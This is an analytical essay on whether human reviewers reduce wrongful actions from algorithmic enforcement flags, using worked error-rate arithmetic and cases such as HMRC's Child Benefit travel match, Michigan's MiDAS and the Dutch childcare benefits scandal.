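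A better tool may therefore make its reviewers look worse. If the specificity of the regulator's tool were raised to 99%, it would produce only 980 false flags. With *w* still at 20%, 196 of them would lead to wrongful actions. If the remaining false flags were harder to recognise and *w* doubled to 40%, 392 would. That is still far fewer than with the original tool, so the improvement is worth having, but it is smaller than the agency would have predicted from its old review figures.

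To measure *w* and *r* properly, an agency has to fully investigate a random sample of flagged cases, including some that reviewers dismissed. Agencies have a reason to re-examine confirmed cases because the firm may appeal, but nobody appeals a dismissal. Without such a sample, the regulator would never learn about the 140 violators its reviewers let go.

### Does review let the agency cast a wider net?

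A defender of human review can fairly object that the proof took the tool's list as given. An agency that penalised every flagged firm automatically would have to set a cautious threshold. If people check each case, the agency can tolerate more false flags, so it can lower the threshold and catch more violators.

Suppose the regulator does this, and the tool's sensitivity rises to 85% while its specificity falls to 88%. The tool now flags 1,700 violators and 11,760 compliant firms. The reviewers work as before.

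| | Original threshold | Lower threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files to review | 6,300 | 13,460 | +7,160 |
| Violators caught | 1,260 | 1,530 | +270 |
| Missed: never flagged | 600 | 300 | −300 |
| Missed: flag dismissed | 140 | 170 | +30 |
| Wrongful actions | 980 | 2,352 | +1,372 |

The objection is a good one. The original tool without review missed 600 violations and led to 4,900 wrongful actions. The lower threshold with review does better on both counts, with 470 missed violations and 2,352 wrongful actions. Without reviewers, the lower threshold would have led to 11,760 wrongful actions, and an agency that could not accept that many would not have set it.

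The formula still holds, however. Process sensitivity is now 85% × 90%, or 76.5%. The lower threshold found the extra violators, while the reviewers dismissed 170 of the 1,700 violators on the new list. The reviewers helped by making the additional false flags bearable. Hiring them without lowering the threshold would not have caught any more violators.

The extra violators also take more work to catch. At the original threshold, reviewers open five files for each violator caught. The additional 7,160 files contain only 300 violators (about 4%, compared with 22% on the original list), so reviewers open between 26 and 27 files for each additional violator caught. At an hour a file, the annual work grows from 6,300 hours to 13,460. Each additional violator caught also comes with about five additional wrongful actions.

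Lowering the threshold can backfire if the agency has no more staff. Reviewers who can open only 6,300 files, and pick them at random from the longer list, will catch about 716 violators, down from 1,260. If they start with the highest scores instead, they will open the same 6,300 files as before, so the lower threshold will change nothing. They could also open all 13,460 files and spend 28 minutes on each instead of an hour. If haste reduces the share of true flags they confirm from 90% to 74%, the whole gain in violators caught disappears. If they dismiss only 60% of the false flags, there will be 4,704 wrongful actions, nearly as many as the original tool produced without review.

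Checking long lists wears people down. Karanicolas cites a trial at the agency that runs Medicare, where software flagged regulations that might be out of date. Staff complained about the number of false positives and the labour of checking an enormous list. Nobody faced a penalty in that trial, but reviewers of flagged enforcement cases have the same workload problem.

This also assumes that reviewers would do equally well on the new files. The face-recognition results suggest that they might find the additional false flags easier to dismiss, since these firms only just cleared the threshold. But the additional violators have the weakest signs of guilt in the data, so reviewers may dismiss more of them too. The regulator would have to measure both rates again after the change.

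A lower threshold also cannot reach every violator without too many reviews and wrongful penalties. Some violations leave no trace in the tool's data. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), a simulation of errors in American food benefits, assumes this is true of income from a job the applicant never disclosed. Such violators score no higher than honest applicants, so to be sure of including them all, an agency would have to lower the threshold until it flagged everyone. In the running example, officials would then review 100,000 files and, at the same error rates, catch 1,800 violators and wrongly penalise 19,600 firms.

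### Following a flagged case to someone else

The other premise was that the agency acts only against parties on the list, but a good official may look beyond it. Suppose the tool flags the metal-plating firm, and the reviewer finds invoices in its file from a haulier that takes away its used acid. The haulier has no licence to carry hazardous waste, and the tool never flagged it. The reviewer passes the haulier's name to an inspector, who confirms one of the 600 missed violations.

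This is an exception to the rule that review can't raise sensitivity. If the reviewer had dismissed no true flags, a single discovery of this kind would lift the process above the tool's 70%. But the reviewer in the running example dismissed the flags of 140 violators, and the discoveries must first make up for those. If one in 20 of the 1,260 confirmed violators led to another, unflagged violator, the agency would catch 63 more, and sensitivity would rise from 63% to about 66%. To pass 70%, more than one in nine would have to lead to another violator.

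Finding the haulier takes an investigation. A reviewer who asks who else was involved, as well as whether to confirm the flag, is doing the job of an official who chooses cases. A reviewer with a daily quota of files and a form that offers only "confirm" and "dismiss" has neither the time nor the means to pursue the haulier. An agency that wants such discoveries has to set aside hours for them and give the reviewer somewhere to send a lead.

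If one lead in three proved sound and each lead took 20 hours to pursue, catching the 63 extra violators would require 189 investigations and 3,780 hours, or 60 hours per violator. The lower threshold took less reviewer time, between 26 and 27 hours for each additional violator, but it also led to 1,372 more wrongful actions. An inspector who stops the haulier's lorry and asks for the licence is much less likely to penalise the wrong firm, although two of every three firms investigated would still be inspected needlessly. Which option is better depends on how much worse a wrongful action is than a missed violation.

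Reviewers can follow leads from flagged cases to people the tool wouldn't flag at any threshold. A tool that scans trading records can't flag someone who passed on inside information but never traded, but an investigator can ask the trader where the tip came from. This works only when something connects the flagged case to the missed one. If a plating firm pours its acid down the drain at night, employs no haulier and files returns that show nothing wrong, other firms' files are unlikely to contain anything that would lead a reviewer to it.

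## How many wrongful actions has human review prevented in practice?

The running example assumed that the reviewer dismissed 80% of the false flags. Estimating the real figure requires comparing the outcomes of similar flags with and without review, which few programmes allow. The best evidence described here comes from the United Kingdom, where HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, ran much the same data match twice. The first time, staff checked each flagged case against payroll records before HMRC stopped anyone's payments, but they did not do so the second time. The check could apparently prevent between a fifth and two-fifths of the wrongful suspensions, well short of 80%. Reviewers elsewhere may do better or worse, depending largely on what evidence they have.

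### The Child Benefit travel match

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but once HMRC has accepted a claim for a newborn, it may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16. If the family emigrates without reporting it, the payments can continue for years. In 2021 HMRC began discussing a remedy with the Home Office, the interior ministry, which holds records of international travel. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of what followed.

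The flags came from a data match that used no machine learning. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with airline passenger data and sent back the details of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. This passenger data is weak evidence of where somebody lives. Airlines supply it before travel, so it includes people who missed the flight or cancelled the trip. The match also left out ferries and the Channel Tunnel, so a family that flew to France and came back by ferry seemed never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries.

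HMRC therefore added a check to its pilot, which ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced compliance staff looked up the matched claimants in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system. If a claimant had evidently kept working in the UK during or after the supposed absence, staff dropped the case and payments continued.

People made this check, using some judgement to allow for gaps in pay, pensions from former employers, international employers, and company directors, whose payroll records are weaker evidence of where they live. HMRC suspended payments to everyone who remained and wrote to ask for proof that they lived in the UK.

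When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved the early payroll check to the end of the enquiry, after claimants had already lost their payments. It had planned to use staff from tax credits, a benefit that had just closed, but they weren't available in time, and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. HMRC staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025 without formally assessing the risks.

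HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making and that its staff suspended the payments themselves, following guidance. The comparison between the two stages is therefore between staff who looked at independent evidence before acting and staff who acted on little more than the flag, not between people and software.

The results up to April 2026 were as follows.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
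|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payroll check cleared the claimant before suspension | 527 | 0 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Payroll check cleared the claimant after suspension | 0 | 5,327 |
| Enquiry found the claimant eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Enquiry found the claimant ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open | 0 | 628 |

Suspending an eligible family's payments is a wrongful action even if the agency later pays the money back. In the pilot, 1,938 of the 4,183 matches were false flags. Staff cleared 527 of these (27%) early, and HMRC suspended payments to the other 1,411 (73%), whom the enquiry later cleared. Staff dismissed a much smaller share of false flags than the running example assumed, even though they were experienced and had a good source of evidence.

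Padgett, in *HMRC 'reviews decision to strip 23,500 claimants of child benefit'*, repeated a Guardian report that as many as 46% of the families targeted were wrongly suspected. The 1,938 false flags explain this figure, since they are 46% of all the matches, but they include the 527 people whose payments never stopped. Among claimants whose payments HMRC did suspend in the pilot, 39% were eligible.

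### Three counts of the same suspensions

Published counts of eligible claimants who lost their payments in the first rollout range from "over 8000" to 17,048. The lower figure comes from the National Audit Office's press release for the audit, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. It matches the 8,829 people HMRC found eligible through the enquiry itself, after they sent documents or confirmed their position by telephone. It omits another 5,327 people whose payments HMRC suspended before the late payroll check cleared them. The two groups total 14,156 people, or 59% of everyone suspended, a percentage given in a note to the same press release.

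The higher figure was HMRC's mistake. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, reported that John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, gave MPs the figure in January 2026, saying that payments had resumed for 17,048 claimants, 71% of the total, by the end of December. He corrected it in March. HMRC had included cases that went through an upfront risk assessment but that it had never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of his letter. An earlier official figure was also too high. Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, put the number of eligible claimants at 14,994 on 30 November.

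In a further letter that September, Marks (2026) set out a revised monthly series.

| Date | Eligible claimants, as first published | Eligible claimants, revised series |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 14,100 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 14,400 |

The best current count is therefore about 14,400 wrongful suspensions out of 23,800, with around 100 enquiries still open in late July.

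The figure of 14,400 could be too high or too low. From the autumn of 2025 HMRC let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some of the 14,400 may live abroad. HMRC also ended the claims of people who never replied, and a few of them may be eligible families who missed the letter or found the form too daunting. HMRC's count of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, while it was reconsidering decisions at claimants' request. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal.

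The timing of the results also caused confusion about how accurate the match was. By the end of December, HMRC had closed 13,800 cases on the revised figures and found only 8% of the claimants ineligible. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, written before the correction, put the share of families known to be claiming incorrectly at 4.3%. In January and February, HMRC closed another 9,500 cases and found about 8,600 of those claimants ineligible. The final share of claimants found ineligible is 39%.

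Families still living in the UK had a strong reason to reply quickly, while people who had emigrated often didn't reply at all, so the first cases to close were mostly false flags. Anyone judging the match in December would have thought it nearly worthless. HMRC officials, however, overestimated its accuracy. In an internal report from mid-November, obtained by The Detail, they still expected 64% of the cases to be ineligible, close to the 61% found in the pilot, although the process had changed considerably since.

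### What was the payroll check worth?

Among the suspended claimants whose cases HMRC had resolved by April 2026, 61% were eligible, compared with 39% in the pilot. The increase may not be entirely due to the missing check, because HMRC had changed other things too.

The Home Office searched five years of travel data in the rollout, compared with 12 months in the pilot. This change was unplanned, and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun. Searching a longer period increases the risk of flagging absences unrelated to the claim, such as a trip that ended before the child was born. Telephone confirmation made it easier for claimants to show that they were eligible, and HMRC initially thought this explained the difference from the pilot. Travellers to most European countries also received a 14-page form with 73 questions, which may have had the opposite effect if some eligible people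 gave up on it.

We can partly separate the effect of the check from that of these changes, because HMRC later trained the new staff to do a simplified version of it by searching the payroll records. Payments to the 5,327 people the staff cleared resumed automatically. If those people had never been suspended, 8,829 (49%) of the remaining 17,839 resolved cases would have involved eligible claimants. This suggests that the missing check accounts for roughly half of the rise from 39% to 61%, and the other changes for the rest.

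There are three ways to estimate how many wrongful suspensions an early check would have prevented in the rollout:

| Basis of the estimate | Wrongful suspensions prevented | Share of the 14,156 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff clear the same share of all matches as in the pilot (13%) | about 3,000 | 21% |
| Staff clear the same share of eligible claimants as in the pilot (27%) | about 3,850 | 27% |
| Staff clear everyone whom the late check cleared | 5,327 | 38% |

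The last estimate may be too high, because the simplified check was less rigorous than the original and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. It may also be too low, because the late check began at the end of October and covered only enquiries that were still open, so it missed employees who had already proved their eligibility another way. HMRC can't fully resolve this because, as Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament in *Child Benefit*, it cannot completely separate the people cleared by payroll records from those cleared by their own evidence.

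Even on the most generous estimate, HMRC would have suspended payments to more than 8,800 eligible families with the payroll check in place. Payroll records cover only employees, so they can't clear a parent who is self-employed or not in paid work, and The Detail reports that people who are self-employed or on benefits make up most of the cases. Officials had to ask those families for evidence, because checking the same payroll records more carefully would not have helped them.

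The check may also have cleared some violators, because a person can move to Spain and keep a British employer. The staff tried to allow for this, but HMRC opened no enquiry into the 527 people they cleared in the pilot. The pilot therefore provides a reasonable estimate of how many wrongful suspensions the check prevented, but not of how many violations it missed.

### Asking before suspending

Of the 14,156 eligible people in the first rollout, 8,829 (62%) got their payments back because staff considered what the claimants themselves sent or said. This human review was fairly thorough, but it came after the suspension, so it could shorten the harm but not prevent it. HMRC had completed its enquiries for 76% of the eligible claimants by mid-November and for 93% by the end of December. It couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average.

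In March 2026 HMRC reversed the order. Staff now check payroll and other records first, then give the claimant a month to reply, and suspend payments only if no reply comes. Hearing from claimants before suspending payments could in principle prevent far more wrongful suspensions than the payroll check, because it uses the evidence that cleared most people in 2025 and also works for people with no employer. Eligible people could still have their payments suspended if they don't receive the letter, don't understand it or can't find the documents within the month.

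HMRC has not yet shown how large the improvement is. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. This may understate the gain, because the early closures in the first rollout were overwhelmingly eligible claimants. If that is happening again, the share found ineligible will rise as the slower cases finish. However, 650 cases are a small part of the total, and HMRC has also added sea and rail data and excluded several groups of claimants, so the result doesn't measure the effect of review alone. Marks also doesn't report how many eligible people have had their payments suspended under the new procedure, which is the most important figure here.

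### Northern Ireland

Claimants in Northern Ireland illustrate the limits of case-by-case review. People there often fly out of a local airport and come home through Dublin, crossing the land border by road. The Home Office has no record of that return, so the match treated them as emigrants. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and eventually found 744 of them eligible, a false-flag share of 90%.

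The problem was already visible in the pilot's results. According to press figures that Padgett repeats, the pilot flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28 had left. Dunton reports that Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases there, which may have been too few to reveal the problem.

That explanation is hard to accept if the press figures are right. If the match had been as unreliable in Northern Ireland as everywhere else, where 46% of its flags were false, HMRC would have expected about 59 false flags among the 129, give or take about six by chance. The actual number was 101. The sample was easily large enough to reveal the problem to anyone who sorted the results by region, but an official reviewing one file at a time would have seen only another family that turned out to live in Northern Ireland.

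HMRC now excludes claimants in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. This prevents a whole class of wrongful suspensions without anyone reviewing the cases. HMRC at first excluded all travellers from Northern Ireland, but in April 2026 it began including those going elsewhere again, after finding that their rate of ineligible claims was comparable with the rest of the UK's.

### Fraud findings in Michigan, with and without staff

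HMRC's two stages differed in how much evidence staff consulted. The difference was starker at Michigan's unemployment agency, where software made some fraud findings alone and staff took part in others. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) used fixed rules and data matches. Between 2013 and 2015 it sent tens of thousands of residents automated notices accusing them of wrongly taking benefits, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*. More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they couldn't pay what they were told they owed. In 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement for 3,000 people it had wrongly accused of fraud.

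When the agency later re-examined its fraud findings, it reversed the great majority of those the software had made alone and a much smaller, though still large, share of those involving staff. The obvious explanation is that staff had stopped many wrongful findings, which may well be true.

But the two groups probably differed. MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire and could record fraud automatically if they didn't reply, so the cases that reached staff would have included more people who had replied. Suppose 90% of the claimants who didn't reply were innocent, compared with 50% of those who did. The error rates would then be 90% and 50% even if staff confirmed every flag they saw. To measure what staff contributed, the agency would have had to send them a random selection of cases and compare the results with the rest.

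A reversed finding is also not always a false flag. Someone may have received too much money through an honest mistake, so the accusation of fraud was wrong but the debt was real. The share of such cases could also differ between the two groups.

MiDAS sometimes spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, the same false inference that Robodebt made with annual income. Staff who accepted this calculation would have confirmed the flag. The difference between the two error rates could therefore reflect a large effect of human review or hardly any, but the agency clearly made many wrongful findings even when staff were involved.

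Michigan now uses an AI tool for a different job, checking food-benefit payments before the state issues them. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told a legislative committee that the tool had done 17,500 of these case reads in three months, and that in about 1,500 reads it had caught more than $150,000 in potential errors. Until someone establishes how many of the errors were real, it is hard to judge either the tool or the people who act on it from this total. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked the department for that sort of evidence.

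### Reviewers with evidence of their own

Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a statistical model's risk score when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect warrant an investigation, and the model, trained on past cases, gives them a risk score. For a time, a software fault caused some of the model's inputs to be computed wrongly, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low for certain families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions with what the scores should have been.

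This evidence is encouraging because the workers did not choose which families got the wrong scores. It suggests that people can notice a mistaken output without being told something is wrong. The workers could presumably do so because they had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records. HMRC's temporary staff had no comparable information when they suspended a payment.

Still, the study can't show how many wrongful actions the workers prevented. They were deciding whether to investigate a family, and an investigation is not a penalty. The corrected score is also only a better prediction, so a worker who rejects a miscalculated score avoids that error but may still be wrong about the child.

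In Queensland, image-recognition software picks out drivers who appear to be holding a phone or wearing a seatbelt incorrectly, and people examine the photographs before the state issues a fine. These reviewers can often see the alleged offence. The state's audit office covered the programme in a 2025 report on the ethical risks of AI. A photograph of a hand holding a phone is far better evidence than a missing return flight, so one would expect Queensland's reviewers to dismiss a larger share of the false flags than HMRC's staff did.

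The drop from flags to fines gives only an upper limit on the number of wrongful fines that reviewers prevented, because they discard blurred photographs of drivers who really were on the phone as well as clear ones of drivers holding a wallet. It also doesn't show how many of the fines are mistaken.

A field test in India came closer to a proper experiment. Tax officials in one state wanted to find bogus firms, which exist only on paper and help other businesses evade tax. Barwahwala and colleagues (2024) trained a machine-learning model on tax returns, and inspectors visited firms it flagged. The researchers left a randomly chosen group of flagged firms uninspected for comparison. The model identified nonexistent firms well, both in the field and in tests on old data, but the inspections produced no significant increase in cancelled registrations or tax recovered.

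A visit to the registered address is about as independent a check as an agency could make. An inspector who finds a working business there has a strong reason to dismiss the flag. But the random comparison measured the effect on enforcement, and it had no group in which the tax department cancelled registrations based on the model's flags alone, so it doesn't show how many honest firms the visits saved from cancellation.

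The study does show that good flags followed by a good check can still lead to very little enforcement. The researchers attributed this partly to the model's training labels, which were an imperfect stand-in for fraud, and partly to the difficulty of fitting its results into the department's existing procedures. An agency in that position would have few wrongful actions to report because it would take few actions of any kind, so its reviewers could not take much credit.

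### Universal Credit reviews

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most working-age benefits, is testing a machine-learning model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to put through a Targeted Case Review, a check of whether a claimant is receiving the right amount. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says a member of staff will always decide each selected case. Its permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, has said the department would consider alternatives if the model doesn't perform as expected.

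That coverage also reports that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. IBTimes UK attributes the figure to research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which studies how public bodies treat people. It isn't the department's own result, and it presumably describes the review programme in general, since the trial of the model is so recent. It is still a useful baseline. If the figure is right, the department reviews nearly four correct claims for every one with an error, and a model that selected cases no better than the present method would leave that ratio unchanged.

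The other 79% are closer to tax audits that end with no change than to wrongful actions, as long as the payments continue during the review. Not every error in the 21% is a violation, because some overpayments begin with an official's mistake or an honest slip on a form. The department says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion, which is evidence that the errors are costly in total but doesn't show how often staff reach the wrong decision.

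HMRC's experience suggests that the number of wrongful suspensions could depend heavily on what an agency does before it stops payments. At the 21% rate, 790 of every 1,000 reviewed claims would be correct. An agency that suspended payments as soon as the model selected a claim would wrongly suspend all 790. Checking existing records first would reduce that to between 490 and 620, if the check worked as well as HMRC's payroll check. If the agency asked for evidence first and suspended only the people who didn't reply, the number would depend on how many honest claimants failed to answer in time, and HMRC has not published a figure from which to estimate that.

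In all three versions, the department could truthfully say that a member of staff decides every case. For the trial to show what human review contributes, the department would have to record the model's original selection, what evidence the reviewer had, whether payments stopped before the decision, and the final outcome after any appeal. A group of claims chosen at random instead of by the model would show whether the model selects better than chance. Having two officials independently decide the same sample of claims would show how much the outcome depends on which official reviews the case.

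## When do reviewers let wrong flags through, and what helps them?

The reviewer in the running example might do much better with a stack of payslips, or much worse with only a risk score and a deadline. An agency can therefore reduce wrongful actions by changing how it sets up the review.

### Dutch parents and the unexplained score

The Dutch tax authorities used a machine-learning model to score childcare benefit applicants on their risk of making incorrect or fraudulent claims. About 583,000 households were receiving the benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated the programme. Nationality was one of the risk factors, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines*. When the model flagged an applicant, a civil servant had to review the case by hand. But Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva report in *Amnesty International calls to ban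 discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* that nobody told the civil servant why the score was high.

A reviewer who knows why a case was flagged can check that reason directly, for example by ringing the nursery when a parent has claimed more hours than it is open. With only a high score to go on, the reviewer has to check everything and will probably find something. If an honest parent fills in 40 entries and has a 2% chance of a slip in each, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or 55%. A reviewer who treats any slip as confirmation of the flag would then confirm more than half of the false flags.

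The Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, mostly from low-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The scandal brought down the government that year. We can't blame all of these accusations on poor review of flags from the authorities' machine-learning model, because a University of Antwerp summary also lists legal, political and socio-economic causes. A later Dutch investigation compared the model's selections with applications that officials had examined for other reasons, and found no sign that officials handled the model's selections more harshly. Officials marked the model's selections for special treatment more often, but the mark seldom led to further action.

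Such tools remained in use after the scandal. The data protection authority wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### Following the machine, or ignoring it

Automation bias, or following a machine's wrong advice, would be the simplest explanation for a reviewer who confirms false flags. Recent experiments do find it, but they often also find *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice even when it is right.

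*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials (143 cases) and the cadets in 3.9% (20 cases). Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets were better at resisting incorrect advice but did not seem any readier to accept correct advice. An enforcement reviewer who also tended to reject correct advice would dismiss flags on real violators.

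These percentages don't measure *w*, the share of false flags that a reviewer confirms. The 143 cases are 9% of the whole public sample, which apparently includes trials where the advice was correct. If the advice had been wrong in a third of the trials, for example, people would have followed the wrong advice in 27% of that third.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested how professionals choose between applicants with and without AI help. First, 528 people did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers trained models on the results to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking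 staff in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. About a third chose without help, a third saw grades from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals mostly disregarded the grades. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. But the AI still affected whether participants favoured men or women. Those without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI did not, and those with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, favoured men. A small influence in the same direction can add up over many decisions, so reviewers who often disagree with a tool can still pass on its bias.

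A warning did not help much either. Participants whom the researchers told that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate still followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. However, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals only the facts that the AI had, so they could not, for example, call a former employer. The experiment is good evidence about reviewers who have nothing to check a recommendation against, but weaker evidence about reviewers who do.

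Gaudeul and colleagues connect their work to research by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc on *selective adherence*, the tendency to accept advice when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. They found no automation bias, as people did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from an expert. This pattern did not appear when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare-benefits scandal, which they suggested had made officials more alert to discrimination.

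The Joint Research Centre's evidence for selective adherence is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences, but they also found that those preferences affected choices about equally with and without AI.

If selective adherence does occur among reviewers, an agency could easily miss it. Suppose a fifth of the regulator's 4,900 false flags fall on firms with immigrant owners, and reviewers wrongly confirm 40% of those flags and 15% of the others. The overall rate is still 20%, and the total is still 980 wrongful actions, but 392 of them are against the immigrant-owned firms. The agency would see this only if it calculated *w* separately for each group.

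### Time, authority and blame

Reviewers also confirm false flags because of how the agency organises their work. According to earlier studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on a machine's advice. A quota can have a similar effect even on a reviewer with no automation bias. An official who must close 20 files in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. If getting a payslip from an employer takes 40 minutes, the official will usually have to decide without it.

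Some agencies also make it harder to dismiss a flag than to confirm it. In Allegheny County, overriding some of the model's scores required a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless dismissals, but a busy worker can also avoid a form and a conversation with a supervisor by accepting the score.

The reviewer may also expect more blame for one kind of mistake than for the other. Let *D* be the blame a reviewer expects after dismissing a flag on a real violator, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. Let *C* be the blame expected after confirming a flag on an innocent firm. If *p* is the chance that the firm is a violator, a reviewer who only wants to avoid blame will confirm when

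*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *D*).

The regulator's tool has a precision of 22%, so *p* is 0.22 for a reviewer who knows only that the tool flagged the file. If *D* is more than 3.5 times *C*, this reviewer will confirm all 6,300 flags. If the two are equal, the reviewer will dismiss all 6,300, including the 1,400 on violators. Changing the blame can therefore only switch the reviewer between confirming every flag and dismissing every flag, unless the reviewer also has evidence that separates guilty firms from innocent ones.

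Decisions in American courts fit this pattern. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence from several places that judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. A judge may fear bad press if a released defendant commits a crime, whereas nobody can show that a detained defendant would have behaved well if released. Judges could have other reasons, though, and the paper does not test this explanation.

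Blame can also fall on the official who accepts a bad match. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong face-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. The three companies behind the system also blamed its operators. Green objects that the chief and the companies had chosen to use a technology that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

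### Green's case against human oversight

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers about particular risk-assessment tools. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some stress the official's discretion, and a few call for "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all of them rely on people for oversight that they mostly can't provide.

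Green cites evidence that police in London judged a live face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In other studies, people overrode algorithms but tended to do so in the wrong cases. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also points out that an agency buys an algorithm because it expects the algorithm to predict better than its staff, yet then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which can be harder than making the predictions themselves.

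Green then argues that oversight policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty tools. If everyone believes that an official will catch the errors, agencies face less pressure to fix or abandon the algorithm. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people criticised it, the service described it as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Green would make agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

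Amnesty International (2026) goes further and calls on governments to ban risk profiling in migration, crime control and social security fraud detection. The ban would cover systems that rely on data and those that rely on fixed rules, even if a person makes the final decision.

The best reply to Green is that reviewers can catch serious errors when they have information the tool lacks. He acknowledges in passing that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors. HMRC's payroll check cleared more than a quarter of the innocent families in its pilot. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which no record can settle on the day of the decision. An enforcement flag usually concerns something that has already happened or not, so the reviewer can check the facts, such as whether the family was in the country, without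 having to judge how well the algorithm predicts.

This reply has a limit, because independent evidence protects people only if the agency requires someone to look for it. The Detroit case also concerned a past event, and the police could have investigated further before making an arrest.

Green also argues that if officials must override an algorithm often, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This is sound advice when the algorithm recommends a decision, but less convincing when it only suggests where to look. Such a tool can be useful even if most of its flags are false, as most of the regulator's are.

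Green's point about legitimacy is harder to answer. HMRC could truthfully say that its staff, not a computer, suspended payments to 14,400 eligible families. For enforcement, Green seems too pessimistic about what reviewers can do, but right that an agency shouldn't defend a tool by pointing to human review it has never tested.

### Designing the review task

Of the ways to help reviewers, giving them separate records to check has the best evidence behind it. However, records can leave out whole groups, as payroll records leave out the self-employed. An agency needs to know which groups its records miss and give people in them another way to clear themselves before it acts.

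Telling reviewers the reason for a flag, which seems an obvious remedy after the Dutch scandal, may not help them catch wrong flags. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, including one where the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how the AI had graded each characteristic, but its bias still affected their choices. A reason probably helps more if the reviewer can check it, as with "No return flight since March", than if it only repeats the accusation, as with "Travel pattern: high risk".

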